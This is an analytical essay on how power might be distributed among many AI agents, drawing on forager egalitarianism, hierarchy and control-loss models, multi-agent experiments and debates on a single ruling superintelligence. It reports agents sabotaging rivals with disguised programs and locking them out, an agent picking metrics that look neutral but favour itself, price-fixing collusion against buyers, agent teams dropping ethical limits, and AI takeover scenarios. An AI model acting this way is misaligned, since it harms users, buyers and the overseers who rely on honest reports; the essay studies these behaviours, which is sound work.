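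Much of the effort goes into preventing anyone from getting ahead. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, a hunter who has killed a large animal must play down his success, and the people who help him carry it home complain loudly about how thin it is. The owner of the first arrow to hit the animal shares out the meat, and he may not be the man who shot it, because men often trade arrows. If someone tries to give orders anyway, others criticize him, ridicule him or disobey. If that fails, the group may shun him, depose him, expel him, move away without him or, as a last resort, kill him.

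This sequence limits free riding, because each person gives up almost nothing by joining in the early sanctions. Free riding returns when a man has frightened the group, since whoever speaks up first may be risking his life. If the group decides to kill him, it often asks one of his relatives to do it, which avoids a cycle of revenge between families. Boehm adds in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic* that a group must be nearly unanimous before it punishes anyone, because otherwise the offender's supporters may defend him and split the band. Gossip helps people detect offences and agree about them. Hunting weapons also made rebellion safer by letting a weaker man kill a stronger one from a distance.

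The model by Gavrilets and colleagues shows how such equality might arise without anyone planning it. Members of a group repeatedly fight. Others who notice a fight may join in, and are more likely to help those they feel goodwill towards. Goodwill grows between people who win together, falls between opponents and fades with time. Small increases in group size, or in the share of fights that members notice, can suddenly take the group from no alliances to at least one very strong one. If the young also inherit their elders' friendships, a single alliance can grow to include the whole group within a few generations. Its members then do about equally well, although their fighting abilities differ greatly.

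This equality doesn't always last. In some simulations the alliance held together while at least one outsider remained to fight against, and broke up through internal quarrels soon after everyone had joined. Gavrilets and colleagues conjecture that equality is stable if

2αNω²/μ > 10 · (var δ / δ̄² + 1 − ω²).

Here N is the size of the group, α is how often each member starts a fight, ω is the share of fights that others notice, and μ is how fast goodwill fades. δ̄ and var δ are the mean and variance of the changes in goodwill after a fight. With 20 members and the model's standard settings, the left side is 200 and the right side is 277.5, and the simulation went through cycles of unity and collapse, as expected. When goodwill fades half as fast, the left side rises to 400, and in that simulation the group settled into equality.

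By this formula, agents that noticed nearly everything and forgot nothing would be good at staying equal. But the individuals in the model never weigh costs and benefits, so they can't decide to free ride. Gavrilets and colleagues warn against applying the model to modern humans for this reason, and the same warning applies to AI agents that do weigh costs and benefits.

Boehm's evidence is also limited. He searched scores of ethnographies and found only a few dozen usable reports of people punishing a would-be ruler, too few for statistics. In one report, from Greenland, a shaman who had killed repeatedly was still intimidating his group when the observers left. Other scholars doubt that equality was ever the rule. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* points to archaeological signs of inequality, including slavery, on the Pacific Northwest coast.

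AI agents may also lack the conditions that helped foragers. Nomads can own and store very little, and almost anyone can get a deadly weapon; *The economics of early inequality* lists both among the usual explanations for their equality. AI agents could accumulate computing power without limit, and only the largest agents might have the best weapons. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that human equality ended when control of weapons, food and information began to matter more than numbers. *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures* (Bryden, Silverman and Powers, 2022) likewise argues that food storage or weapons could let one individual control large amounts of resources, and so move a group towards a single long-term leader.

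Group size and the ability to leave also matter. Bands usually have 20 to 30 members, according to *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, and hierarchies commonly return in societies of hundreds or thousands. Desertion works only if there is somewhere else to go. In the simulations of *Modelling the role of environmental circumscription in the evolution of inequality*, inequality could grow faster when leaving was harder. An AI agent that depends on one supplier of electricity or chips can't leave as easily as a forager.

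A coalition of equals may also do little for people outside it. The equality that Boehm describes held mainly among men, and *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* notes that women's position in forager societies ranged from near equality to the worst forms of subordination. Members could also be in danger. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* points out that an alliance that can safely kill the strongest man can kill anyone else, so even a reputation for selfishness or for bringing bad luck could be fatal. The alliance stops one individual from dominating, but it puts everyone under strong pressure to conform.

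### Three equals with incompatible tasks

Anthropic also tested what happens when equal agents have incompatible goals. It told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. The copies shared the machine that ran the software and started with no information about one another. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

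The agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, sometimes with programs disguised as harmless or as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent wins by force, locking the others out; all but one give up, which Anthropic calls passivity; all three agree to a truce; or time runs out with the conflict unsettled.

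With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, while with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never ended. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful programs and asked a human to decide. But in some episodes, an agent running one of the more capable models, Mythos 5 or its predecessor Mythos Preview, shut the others out before restoring their access and making peace.

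Equal power did not prevent attacks. The setting favoured offence, because an agent could win by locking out the others first. It also gave the agents little reason to form a coalition, since any two that defeated the third would still have wanted different languages. The agents made peace because they recognised that their rivals were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. This is encouraging evidence about how some present models will behave, but weak evidence about societies of superhuman agents, because these agents were copies of one model and could appeal to humans.

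In several episodes the Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute themselves by holding a contest over which version of the software performed best. The agent using the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour it. When it won, the losers accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for.

### Equals against outsiders

Agents that can unite against a leader can also unite against customers, competitors or humans. Anthropic found an example in a pricing game where three to eight agents bought the same goods at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. In such a game, which economists call Bertrand competition, buyers choose the cheapest seller, so competing sellers should undercut one another until almost no profit is left.

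When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still colluded by matching each other's publicly listed prices to the penny.

A standard calculation shows what usually makes such agreements fragile. Suppose that n sellers split a total profit of M equally in every round, and that each values profit in the next round at a fraction d of profit now. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth M/(n(1 − d)) to each. A seller that undercuts the rest gets almost all of M once and nothing afterwards, if the others respond with a price war. Keeping the agreement therefore pays if

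d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

d must be at least 0.67 for three sellers, 0.875 for eight, and 0.999 for a thousand. Large groups should therefore find it harder to fix prices, just as they find it harder to restrain a leader. Agents that think alike may find both easier, but they can also fail together. In another of Anthropic's games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the agents settled on the same strategy and then stopped cooperating at the same moment, which hurt them all.

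The result is not limited to Claude. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which pricing agents built on language models arrived at prices above the competitive level or divided markets among themselves. The sellers remain separate firms with separate profits, and none rules the others. A test for domination among the sellers would therefore find none, even though the arrangement harms everyone who buys from them. A society of a thousand equal AIs could harm humanity in the same way.

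### Agents that treat others as surroundings

Trivedi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, doubt that a superintelligence built by today's methods would cooperate well with anyone. Developers train a model on fixed data, adjust it against a fixed measure of good answers and test it on fixed problems, none of which change in response to what the model does. An agent that learns this way may come to treat other agents as part of its surroundings, to predict and exploit. Trivedi and colleagues call this way of training solipsistic, after the philosophical view that only one's own mind exists.

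In the standard mathematics of machine learning, the probability that an action in one situation leads to another doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Among other agents it does, because they see the policy and adjust to it. Trivedi and colleagues imagine three restaurant-booking systems in San Francisco that learn to make false reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with many empty tables. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that the harder an agent exploits patterns in past behaviour, the sooner others change that behaviour. A leader trained on a period when its rivals never combined could wrongly assume they never will, and provoke them into forming the coalition that stops it.

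The paper argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to predict how others will adapt, because a new kind of agent creates situations with no precedent to learn from, others may react to the prediction itself, and the possible combinations of reactions quickly become too many to calculate. These difficulties are real, but they apply to every agent and don't show that a much more capable one couldn't handle them better than its rivals. The paper makes an argument about training methods and reports no experiment of its own. The truces among Mythos 5 agents count somewhat against that argument, since they show that a present model can take its rivals' aims into account, at least when the rivals are copies of itself.

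Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society arrives at good arrangements and avoids bad ones. Price-fixing agents coordinate very well but do not cooperate in this sense. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that competition does not produce cooperation by itself, though it can if the same parties meet repeatedly and can recognise one another, if reputation and punishment work, and if bad behaviour dies out before it does too much damage. But AI agents often deal with one another anonymously or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or operate them through shells that hide who is responsible. A leader could use such shells to spread its power across a hundred apparently separate small agents, and its rivals might not realise there was a leader to combine against until it was too late.

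## What holds a chain of command together

Equals who want to act together have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust everyone to carry it out. A chain of command replaces most of this work with orders. A thousand equals who all deal directly with one another have 499,500 relationships to maintain, while one commander with 999 subordinates has 999. If every agent passes an order to ten others, it reaches a million agents in six steps.

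Ranks also help divide work, because an agent that can see the whole task can give each of the others a separate part. And ranks settle disputes that might otherwise continue until one side gave up. The authority to settle disputes can be very narrow. When Anthropic set 45 agents to search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws, the agents organised themselves on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided only whether each reported flaw was genuine and new.

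A chain of command depends partly on whether subordinates accept their orders. The economist Herbert Simon described authority as an arrangement in which a worker lets a boss choose the worker's actions within an "area of acceptance" (quoted in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*). On this view, a chain holds while each rank's orders stay within the limits that the rank below accepts, and needs force beyond them. But some drawbacks of command arise even when everyone obeys.

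### Losses on the way down

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used one of these costs to explain why firms don't grow for ever. He defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out. If that fraction is the same at every layer, and no layer repairs the losses of the one before, the share of the original intention that survives *n* layers is

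a^n.

Small differences in *a* matter a great deal in a long chain:

| Share kept at each layer | After 3 layers | After 6 layers | After 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 0.97 | 91% | 83% | 69% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 94% | 89% |

Here a layer means one hand-over from superior to subordinate. Reports lose content on the way up, just as orders do on the way down. If a commander six layers above the lowest rank acts on a report from that rank, the report and the resulting order go through 12 hand-overs. If each hand-over preserves 90 per cent of the content, only 28 per cent survives the round trip.

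Williamson argued that the loss occurs even if subordinates want exactly what their superiors want. He drew on experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings from one person to the next. In one series, 18 people each redrew the previous person's picture, and an owl became a recognisable cat.

His model of the firm sets this loss against the gains from size. In a simplified version, each manager directs *s* subordinates. A worker at the bottom produces output worth *v* if orders arrive intact, and costs *c*, including a share of the managers' pay. With *k* layers of hand-over the firm has s^k workers, and its profit is

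s^k · (v·a^k − c).

Each extra layer multiplies the workforce but reduces what each worker contributes. Suppose every manager directs ten subordinates, and each worker costs 1 and could produce 2. If *a* is 0.90, profit is highest with six layers and a million workers, and a seventh layer turns it into a loss. If *a* is 0.99, the best number of layers is 68, which would require far more workers than there are atoms in the solar system. A modest improvement in control can therefore remove this limit in practice, and energy, materials or distance would stop the growth instead.

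An organisation can also keep control by having fewer layers. A million workers need six layers of hand-over if each superior directs ten subordinates, but only two if each directs a thousand. A superior with a thousand subordinates has less attention for each, so *a* may fall. An AI that could follow a thousand subordinates closely would largely avoid this trade-off.

Economists have disputed whether losses must multiply in this way. According to van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, one rival model from 1980 allowed monitoring to correct errors along the chain. They reject it because a copy can never be more faithful than its original. Their objection is weaker for machines, because a digital order can pass through any number of relays unchanged, and the lowest agent can check the commander's signature on the original text. Machines can still lose the meaning, though, because an order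 such as "secure the power supply" leaves each layer to work out the details.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn add a more alarming possibility, that control can collapse suddenly. In their simulation, a boss needs good information to ask good questions and needs good answers to stay informed. In eight of ten runs, each lasting 100 decision periods, control fell abruptly and never recovered. In the other two, it collapsed when the simulation ran for longer. But control never collapsed in an earlier version, in which answer quality was proportional to question quality. The collapses appeared only after the modellers assumed that poor questions bring disproportionately poor answers. The simulation therefore shows how a stable-looking hierarchy could fail, but gives little reason to think that every hierarchy must. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also expect groups without ranks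 to fail in the same way, because a large group needs some centre that collects and distributes information.

### What language models lose when they delegate

Current language models lose a lot of information when they delegate work. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated delegated work in 52 professional fields and found that even leading models corrupted an average of 25 per cent of a document's content over long jobs. The errors were few but severe, and they accumulated unnoticed. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) studied pairs of models in which one plans a search and the other carries it out. In one case, the second model could not open a World Bank page because the site blocked automated access. The planner learns of such a failure only if the second model reports it.

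Some parts of an order are more likely than others to be lost as it passes down a chain of command. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that acted as a consultancy or a software company. Across 12 tasks, the teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at following ethical rules. Agents that worked on a narrow part of the problem dropped ethical limits that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. A ruler could sincerely order its subordinates to gain territory without harming humans, and they could pursue the territory but neglect the limit on harm. The formula doesn't capture this danger because it treats intent as a single quantity.

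One remedy is to restrict the authority each agent passes on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that if 3 per cent of the original intent is lost at each step, a chain of ten agents loses about 26 per cent of it. It recommends that no agent delegate wider powers than it received, which limits the damage but does not restore the lost intent. It also recommends that at least one agent in the chain check the work against an independent source, because a monitor that is itself an agent also needs monitoring.

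A layer of command can add errors, but it can also remove them if the superior checks the work and can recognise a mistake. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, estimated that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked without communicating, but only 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator that checked results before combining them.

### Generals, officials and copies

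Disloyalty makes these losses worse, and Beren Millidge thinks it is the main reason no ancient empire took over the world. A pharaoh can't lead every campaign himself, so he has to appoint a general, who may try to take his throne, and officials, who may keep the taxes they collect. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another but has its own interests and knows things the other does not.

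An AI could send a copy of itself in place of the general and stay in constant contact with that copy. Millidge suggests that coordination costs might then disappear, allowing single powers to grow much larger than any in history. In Williamson's terms, *a* would approach 1.

This would make a hierarchy more stable but potentially more dangerous for those at the bottom. Subjects of past empires had some freedom because orders arrived late or local officials ignored them. Subjects of an empire of copies would lose this protection, and how well they lived would depend almost entirely on what the ruler wanted.

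The argument assumes that copies share the original's goals, which identical software does not guarantee. In Anthropic's experiment with incompatible tasks, the agents that sabotaged one another were copies of one model with different instructions. Even identical instructions can produce rivals if they refer to the agent that follows them. Two identical robots, each programmed to protect itself, have different goals because each protects a different robot. A ruler that wanted power for itself would therefore create competitors by copying itself, while one that wanted the world to be a certain way would create allies.

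Distance would also limit an empire of copies. No signal travels faster than light, so a message takes at least three minutes to reach Mars and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the sun. The delay is more of a problem for agents that think faster. At a thousand times human speed, three minutes is like 50 hours, and even the tenth of a second that a signal needs to reach the far side of the Earth by optical cable is like 100 seconds. A copy on Mars would have to make most decisions alone, and a copy near another star would be practically independent.

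A copy that learns from its surroundings will change. If the match between its goals and the original's fell by 1 per cent a year, and nobody corrected it, 37 per cent of the match would remain after a century. The original would change too, perhaps faster if it kept improving itself. Frequent updates could keep the two alike, but they become harder as the distance grows. A copy that stopped learning would keep following its old instructions, but its knowledge would be out of date when new problems arose.

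Communication delays and drift among copies don't seem like serious obstacles for an AI that commands through copies of itself on one planet. But if its empire spread across several stars, it could gradually split into separate powers descended from the same AI.

### Efficiency, robustness and the captured leader

The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes two ways a group can act as a single agent. The parts have little autonomy in a centralised agent and a lot in a distributed one. Ngo considers centralised agents more efficient and distributed agents more robust, meaning better at handling situations nobody predicted. He acknowledges that robustness is hard to define mathematically, because a definition would have to cover situations that nobody can list in advance.

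A centralised agent is especially vulnerable through its leader. An enemy that deceives, impersonates or takes control of the leader gains control of everything below it. Accurate transmission then helps the enemy, because the lower ranks carry out false orders as faithfully as real ones. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of subverting any one agent, and therefore the same chance of capturing a group that obeys a single leader. If nine equals act only by majority vote, the attacker must subvert at least five of them, and its chance falls to about 0.09 per cent if the attempts are independent. If all nine are copies with the same flaw, the chance is 10 per cent again.

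The decision theorist Wei Dai objected that Ngo's distinction poorly fits one likely case, a group of many autonomous agents of equal rank that all care about exactly the same things. They might be copies of one AI, or they might have agreed to replace their different values with a compromise. Dai expects such agents to coordinate easily, since none could gain by lying to the rest. He guessed that Ngo would call the group centralised, and thought this misleading because human hierarchies have unequal ranks and conflicting values.

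Ngo replied that agents can share values without trusting one another, such as citizens who all hate a dictator but can't organise to remove him. Dai answered that these citizens don't share values, because each would prefer somebody else to take the risk. Ngo agreed that the example was imperfect and offered a better one. Two agents may have exactly the same goals but not be sure that they do. Each would then rather keep its resources than give them to a partner that might be lying, and both could end up worse off.

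Ngo thinks the important question is how a group escapes such traps. He calls a group centralised if it appoints a leader, even if its members share all their values, and distributed if it relies on each member's honesty and other cooperative habits. An example of a distributed group is a small town where people leave goods on an unattended stall and trust buyers to pay. Dai thinks ordinary self-interest explains why the buyers pay, because a thief who was seen would lose far more in reputation than the goods are worth. Ngo hopes for a third kind, the coalitional agent, that would be both efficient and robust.

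Much depends on whether AI agents can verify one another's values. If they can, Dai's like-minded equals could act as quickly as an army, with no commander for an enemy to capture. Otherwise, an impostor could exploit their trust, and they might need a leader or strict procedures. A group of equals that came to control everything important would still be a singleton.

### Flat and ranked teams at work

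Experiments with language models have compared command with self-organisation, but they measure how well teams perform tasks, not their political stability. The agents in these teams had no territory or wealth to fight over and nothing to gain by overthrowing a manager. A team could write excellent reports under a leader and still break up in a struggle for power. The results are more useful as evidence about the drawbacks of command.

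*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested the effect of letting a manager send work back. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, and wrote a business report about a gaming laptop from its specifications and customer reviews. The manager could reject work and order up to two revisions in the ranked version, but could only comment in the flat one. Both versions used the same models in the same roles and covered the same 43 laptops, giving 86 reports.

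A panel of five language models rated the flat teams' reports more useful, by 4.72 to 4.62 on a five-point scale, and somewhat clearer. The ranked teams used 51.5 per cent more tokens, the word fragments that models process. Their reports contained 53 per cent more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", but were no longer than the flat teams' reports. The ranked teams' first drafts did not differ significantly from the flat teams' reports in hedging, length or variety of vocabulary. The difference appeared after the manager asked for changes, when the writer typically kept most of the draft but softened its claims and added qualifications.

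The gap in quality is small, and two human raters did not confirm it. They compared the reports for 20 laptops and preferred the flat version in 21 of 39 choices that were not ties, which is close to chance. One preferred it in 14 of 20 and the other in 7 of 19. The versions also differed in more than authority, because the ranked manager read the team's whole record while the flat manager read only the latest piece of work. The finding about hedging is firmer because it comes from counting words, though some of the added caution might have been justified.

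Both versions reported the laptops' specifications almost perfectly, so a manager had little to correct there. Agachan and colleagues suggest that this may explain why earlier studies disagree. One study found that flat teams did better on commonsense and social reasoning, while another found that ranked teams did better at answering questions about texts, where a manager can check the answer. Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager is worth having when it can verify the work and does harm when it can only give an opinion.

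Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran a much larger comparison, with about 25,000 tasks, eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. She mainly compared a coordinator that assigned all the roles with an arrangement called Sequential, in which agents worked in a fixed order. Each agent saw the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or decided to contribute nothing. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sequential scored 0.875 and the coordinator 0.767, on a scale from 0.25 to 1. The gaps were similar with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

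Agents with complete freedom did worst in a pilot with eight agents running the weaker GPT-4.1-mini. They all chose their roles at the same moment, knowing only who had done what on earlier tasks, and scored 0.503, largely because they duplicated one another's work. Sequential scored 0.724 and the coordinator 0.640. Less capable models could also do better with less freedom. In a separate test, GLM-5 scored lower when it chose its own roles than with fixed ones (0.519 against 0.574), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher (0.594 against 0.574).

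The results therefore don't fully support the title's advice to drop the hierarchy. Someone outside the team still imposed the order of work, and the two main arrangements differed in more than rank. The coordinator's subordinates worked in parallel without seeing one another's results, while agents in the Sequential arrangement saw everything their predecessors had finished. This extra information may explain some of the Sequential arrangement's advantage. Working in sequence also takes time, because with 256 agents the last must wait for 255 others. All the scores came from language-model judges, and the tasks were artificial.

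The comparison by Kim and colleagues gave a more mixed picture. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with equal computing budgets. These are the average changes in performance relative to a single agent:

| Task | With a coordinator | Peers who debate |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Office tasks | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Web research | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Software repair | −3.1% | −5.4% |
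| Planning in a game | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The task mattered far more than rank. Financial analysis divides easily into parts that agents can study separately. The game required steps that each depended on earlier ones, and every kind of team did worse at it than one agent working alone.

*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides only weak evidence that mixing command and autonomy works better than either alone. The paper tested 15 settings ranging from full central control to full decentralisation, and in five of six cases some intermediate setting beat both extremes. But 13 of the 15 settings were intermediate, so if all were equally good, an intermediate one would come first by chance about 87 per cent of the time, or in roughly five cases out of six.

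Anthropic's test came closest to a large organisation. It gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy browser game for people to play. It told some groups only to form teams, gave others a list of the types of team to form, and gave others a chief executive whose assignments they had to accept. The instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling controls and a pace no human could follow, so any benefit of leadership may have been impossible to see.

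Anthropic found that choosing a model whose agents cooperated well improved results more than appointing someone to direct them. Agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared program but combined few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflict mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked extensively on shared files and still combined most of their changes.

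Groups can also coordinate without a manager or constant conversation. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents left their results in a shared, searchable store that ranked each result partly by how often other agents cited it. With the same amount of computing, they did better than a team with a coordinator, and their performance kept improving as the group grew to 128 agents. Because the results stayed in the store, the group could continue when some members failed. But whoever controlled the store or its ranking rule would have great influence over what everyone else read.

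### Whether capable agents need dominance

The ranks found among animals and humans may be a poor guide to AI societies if more capable agents can coordinate without orders. John Wentworth argues this about dominance in *Three Notions of “Power”*, where he defines dominance by who backs down when another is aggressive. In many animals this produces a consistent ranking, so if Carol gives way to Bob, and Bob to Alice, Carol also gives way to Alice. Wentworth sees the ranking as a simple device that evolved to spare animals of limited intelligence from damaging fights. He thinks humans crave high rank for its own sake, but a capable AI would rely more on bargaining power and its own ability to get things done.

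He adds that hierarchies scale badly. Markets pass on information and incentives through prices, at least where people can divide production into standard goods whose quality they can check. A chain of command has no such mechanism, so a growing company soon has to wait for decisions from a few busy executives. An AI able to follow everything in the company could remove the delay, but Wentworth thinks it would then do all the work itself. This is doubtful, because an agent that understands every part of a job may still need others to act far away, where its own instructions would arrive too late.

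One critic replied that dominance underlies defence, law and taxation, and would remain essential among more intelligent agents. On this view, the power to make credible threats is what matters, and a habit of backing down is only a symptom. The critic identifies a gap in Wentworth's argument, because an AI without any instinct for rank would still have a reason to obey an agent that could destroy it.

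Wentworth accepts that AI societies might need a single party to control the use of force, but denies that this would require many levels of rank. A government could enforce property rights and contracts and otherwise let everyone trade as they liked. A thousand agents could be equals under that government, although the society would still have a ruler.

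## Peace enforced from the top

The main argument for hierarchy is that an authority with a monopoly on force could stop wars between the agents below it. Equals can unite against an agent that grows too strong, but they may not have time to unite against a small one that secretly builds a weapon able to kill everyone.

The danger rises with the number of agents that could build such a weapon. Suppose that each of N agents has a probability q of using one in any given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one agent does so within T years is

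1 − (1 − q)^(N·T).

If q is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster over a century is 1 per cent with one armed agent, about 5 per cent with five, and more than 99.99 per cent with a thousand. To make the thousand as safe as the five, an enforcer would have to stop 99.5 per cent of their attempts. These figures leave out the risk that the enforcer itself uses the weapons.

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* adds that delay makes enforcement harder. The cost of training an AI of a given ability falls quickly, so each year more people can afford a dangerous one, and policing them all takes more intrusive methods. The essay also argues that defence probably could not keep up, because an attacker can choose whichever threat the defenders have neglected. For example, releasing two engineered diseases at once costs far less than preparing for several.

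Problems other than weapons may also need a top authority. Arms races waste resources even when no war follows, as Bostrom points out, and a race to colonise space could use up much of what the colonists were racing to get. An authority created early enough could also prevent one power from gaining a decisive advantage and taking nearly everything for itself.

### One ruler or several

The top could be a single agent, or a group of large agents that stay separate but jointly enforce rules on everyone else. The essay on offence-dominant weapons predicts a group of two, the United States and China. According to the essay, both governments will nationalise their leading AI laboratories and then see an interest in keeping dangerous AI from anyone else, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The two governments could be a singleton without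 merging if they acted together as a single authority that nobody could challenge.

A governing group has to police its own members as well as everyone else. If the members are equally strong and their strengths add, two governors can only deter each other. With three, any two can defeat the third. With five, a lone rebel faces four opponents, but a faction of three could still overpower the other two and rule without them.

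Division among the governors might protect the people below them. According to the same essay, one governor who cared about those people could restrain the others by threatening retaliation, just as North Korea's nuclear weapons deter the far stronger United States. A critic replied that North Korea's own citizens have no such weapon against the government that oppresses them. In the critic's view, ordinary people gained political power when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and they will keep it only if they can still hurt the powerful.

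The critic therefore welcomes cheap offensive weapons, while the essay proposes suppressing them. The main disagreement is about what small groups will be able to do. The critic thinks such groups could harm the strongest powers but never defeat them. If so, widespread weapons might restrain rulers without ending the world. But if a small group could kill everyone, the calculation for a thousand armed agents applies.

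### Governors and tenants

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people debate AI risk, described how a top level might work. Every intelligent being that originated on Earth would be either a governing superintelligence or the tenant of one. Tenants could live as they liked but would need their governor's permission to do anything very disruptive. The governors would supervise all hardware that could run an AI, so no tenant could secretly improve itself into a rival. The commenter thought AIs well below superintelligence might be able to set this up, and that either one governor or many would do, since either could control the tenants.

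One critic could picture no stable long-term future except one of governors and tenants, but he doubted that several governors could trust one another. Humans cooperate largely because they need each other's help and enjoy having friends. An AI can copy itself instead of looking for partners, and may not care about friendship. Some theorists expect AIs to build trust by reading each other's code. The critic thought this impossible for systems that learn, because their behaviour depends on learned connections that nobody can read like a program.

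The proposer answered that governors could talk, offer incentives, and learn to predict one another the way they learn about anything else. The critic replied that incentives work only while a partner cannot escape them. A governor might keep its promises for a thousand years because it was too weak to break them, and then break them once it was strong enough.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) suggests that parties with different values could agree on a compromise, design an AI whose goal is to uphold it, and give that AI enough military power to enforce it. No party would then have to rely on another's future goodwill. They would still have to trust the AI's design, including that nobody had secretly made it loyal to them. The arrangement would also make the AI a single ruler once it was armed.

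The Culture, in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels, is a civilisation governed by benign, vastly intelligent Minds that run starships and look after the humans on board. The AI safety researcher plex discussed it with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. plex sees the Culture as a kind of singleton, because the Minds have in effect merged their values and would unite to stop any one of them that began to do something repulsive.

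Without such enforcement, plex expects Minds that devote fewer resources to humans to outcompete those that devote more. A rule requiring every ship to carry 100,000 conscious humans would not help much, because competing Minds would use as few resources as possible to meet it. Tang compared this to planting plastic flowers to fulfill a duty to keep a garden.

Banks chose to make most of his Minds good, so his novels are not evidence that real ones would be. If most Minds were indifferent to humans and agreed to devote no resources to them, they could unite to use the same enforcement against a Mind that did.

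Tang preferred many local AI stewards, each caring only for its own community, but plex doubted that powerful systems would stay within such limits. Bostrom describes another possibility, a moral code that tells agents to favour others who follow it. Once enough agents follow the code and can check on one another, the rest have a selfish reason to join. If the code were detailed enough to coordinate the whole society, Bostrom would call the result a singleton, even though nobody had taken command.

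### The case for extreme concentration

Herd (2026) argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that the safest available future may be one where a single person or small group controls an obedient superintelligence. He thinks such concentrated power is fairly likely anyway, because developers will probably learn to make AI follow instructions before they learn to give it good values.

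He starts from the motives of past tyrants. Most monarchs risked torture and death if they lost power, so they had reason to crush anyone who might threaten them. They also needed their subjects' labour and land. Russian nobles, for example, seem to have treated their serfs worst when they themselves faced financial ruin, and Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear and could make every subject rich at almost no cost.

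Rulers' ignorance caused much of the remaining suffering, whereas an honest superintelligence would tell its ruler the truth. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed in later years. Herd estimates that under dictatorships, famines caused by mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as deliberate killing did, though he says the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that rulers foresaw and accepted.

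Herd also believes that most people have more empathy than sadism and that their character depends heavily on their circumstances. He thinks competition for power makes people worse, so secure power should make them better, especially over centuries of reflection and good advice. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one ruler at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of a truly horrible person in control, leading to a truly horrible outcome, at 1 to 10 per cent. He says his uncertainty is large.

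Herd also argues against distributing advanced AI widely. A firearm gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but he compares advanced AI to "a gun that can turn into a nuke", because it can invent new weapons and build still better AI. If many people had such an AI, the first to attack might win, and the most vicious would have the fewest scruples about attacking. Preventing such attacks would require detailed surveillance of every computer and factory. Whoever ran the surveillance would hold ultimate power, which would defeat the purpose of distributing AI widely, though Herd allows that encryption might let many parties share control of the surveillance. He also says that he would be undecided if there were no danger of AIs pursuing goals of their own, and that he would rather see AI development slow down or pause.

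He thinks a small group would probably be safer than one person. If each of five people independently had a 5 per cent chance of being horrible, there would be about a 0.1 per cent chance that at least three were, but a 23 per cent chance that at least one was. The group is therefore much safer than a single ruler if the AI obeys only the majority, but much more dangerous if any member can use the AI to overthrow the others.

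Herd developed his argument in a written debate with cousin_it, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey…* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026). cousin_it points out that Leopold treated Belgians well while he brutalised the Congolese, and argues that abuse depends on the difference in power, not on the ruler's other circumstances. cousin_it adds that being useless to the ruler doesn't protect people either, since the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour but still took their land. cousin_it also expects rulers to demand an AI that flatters them.

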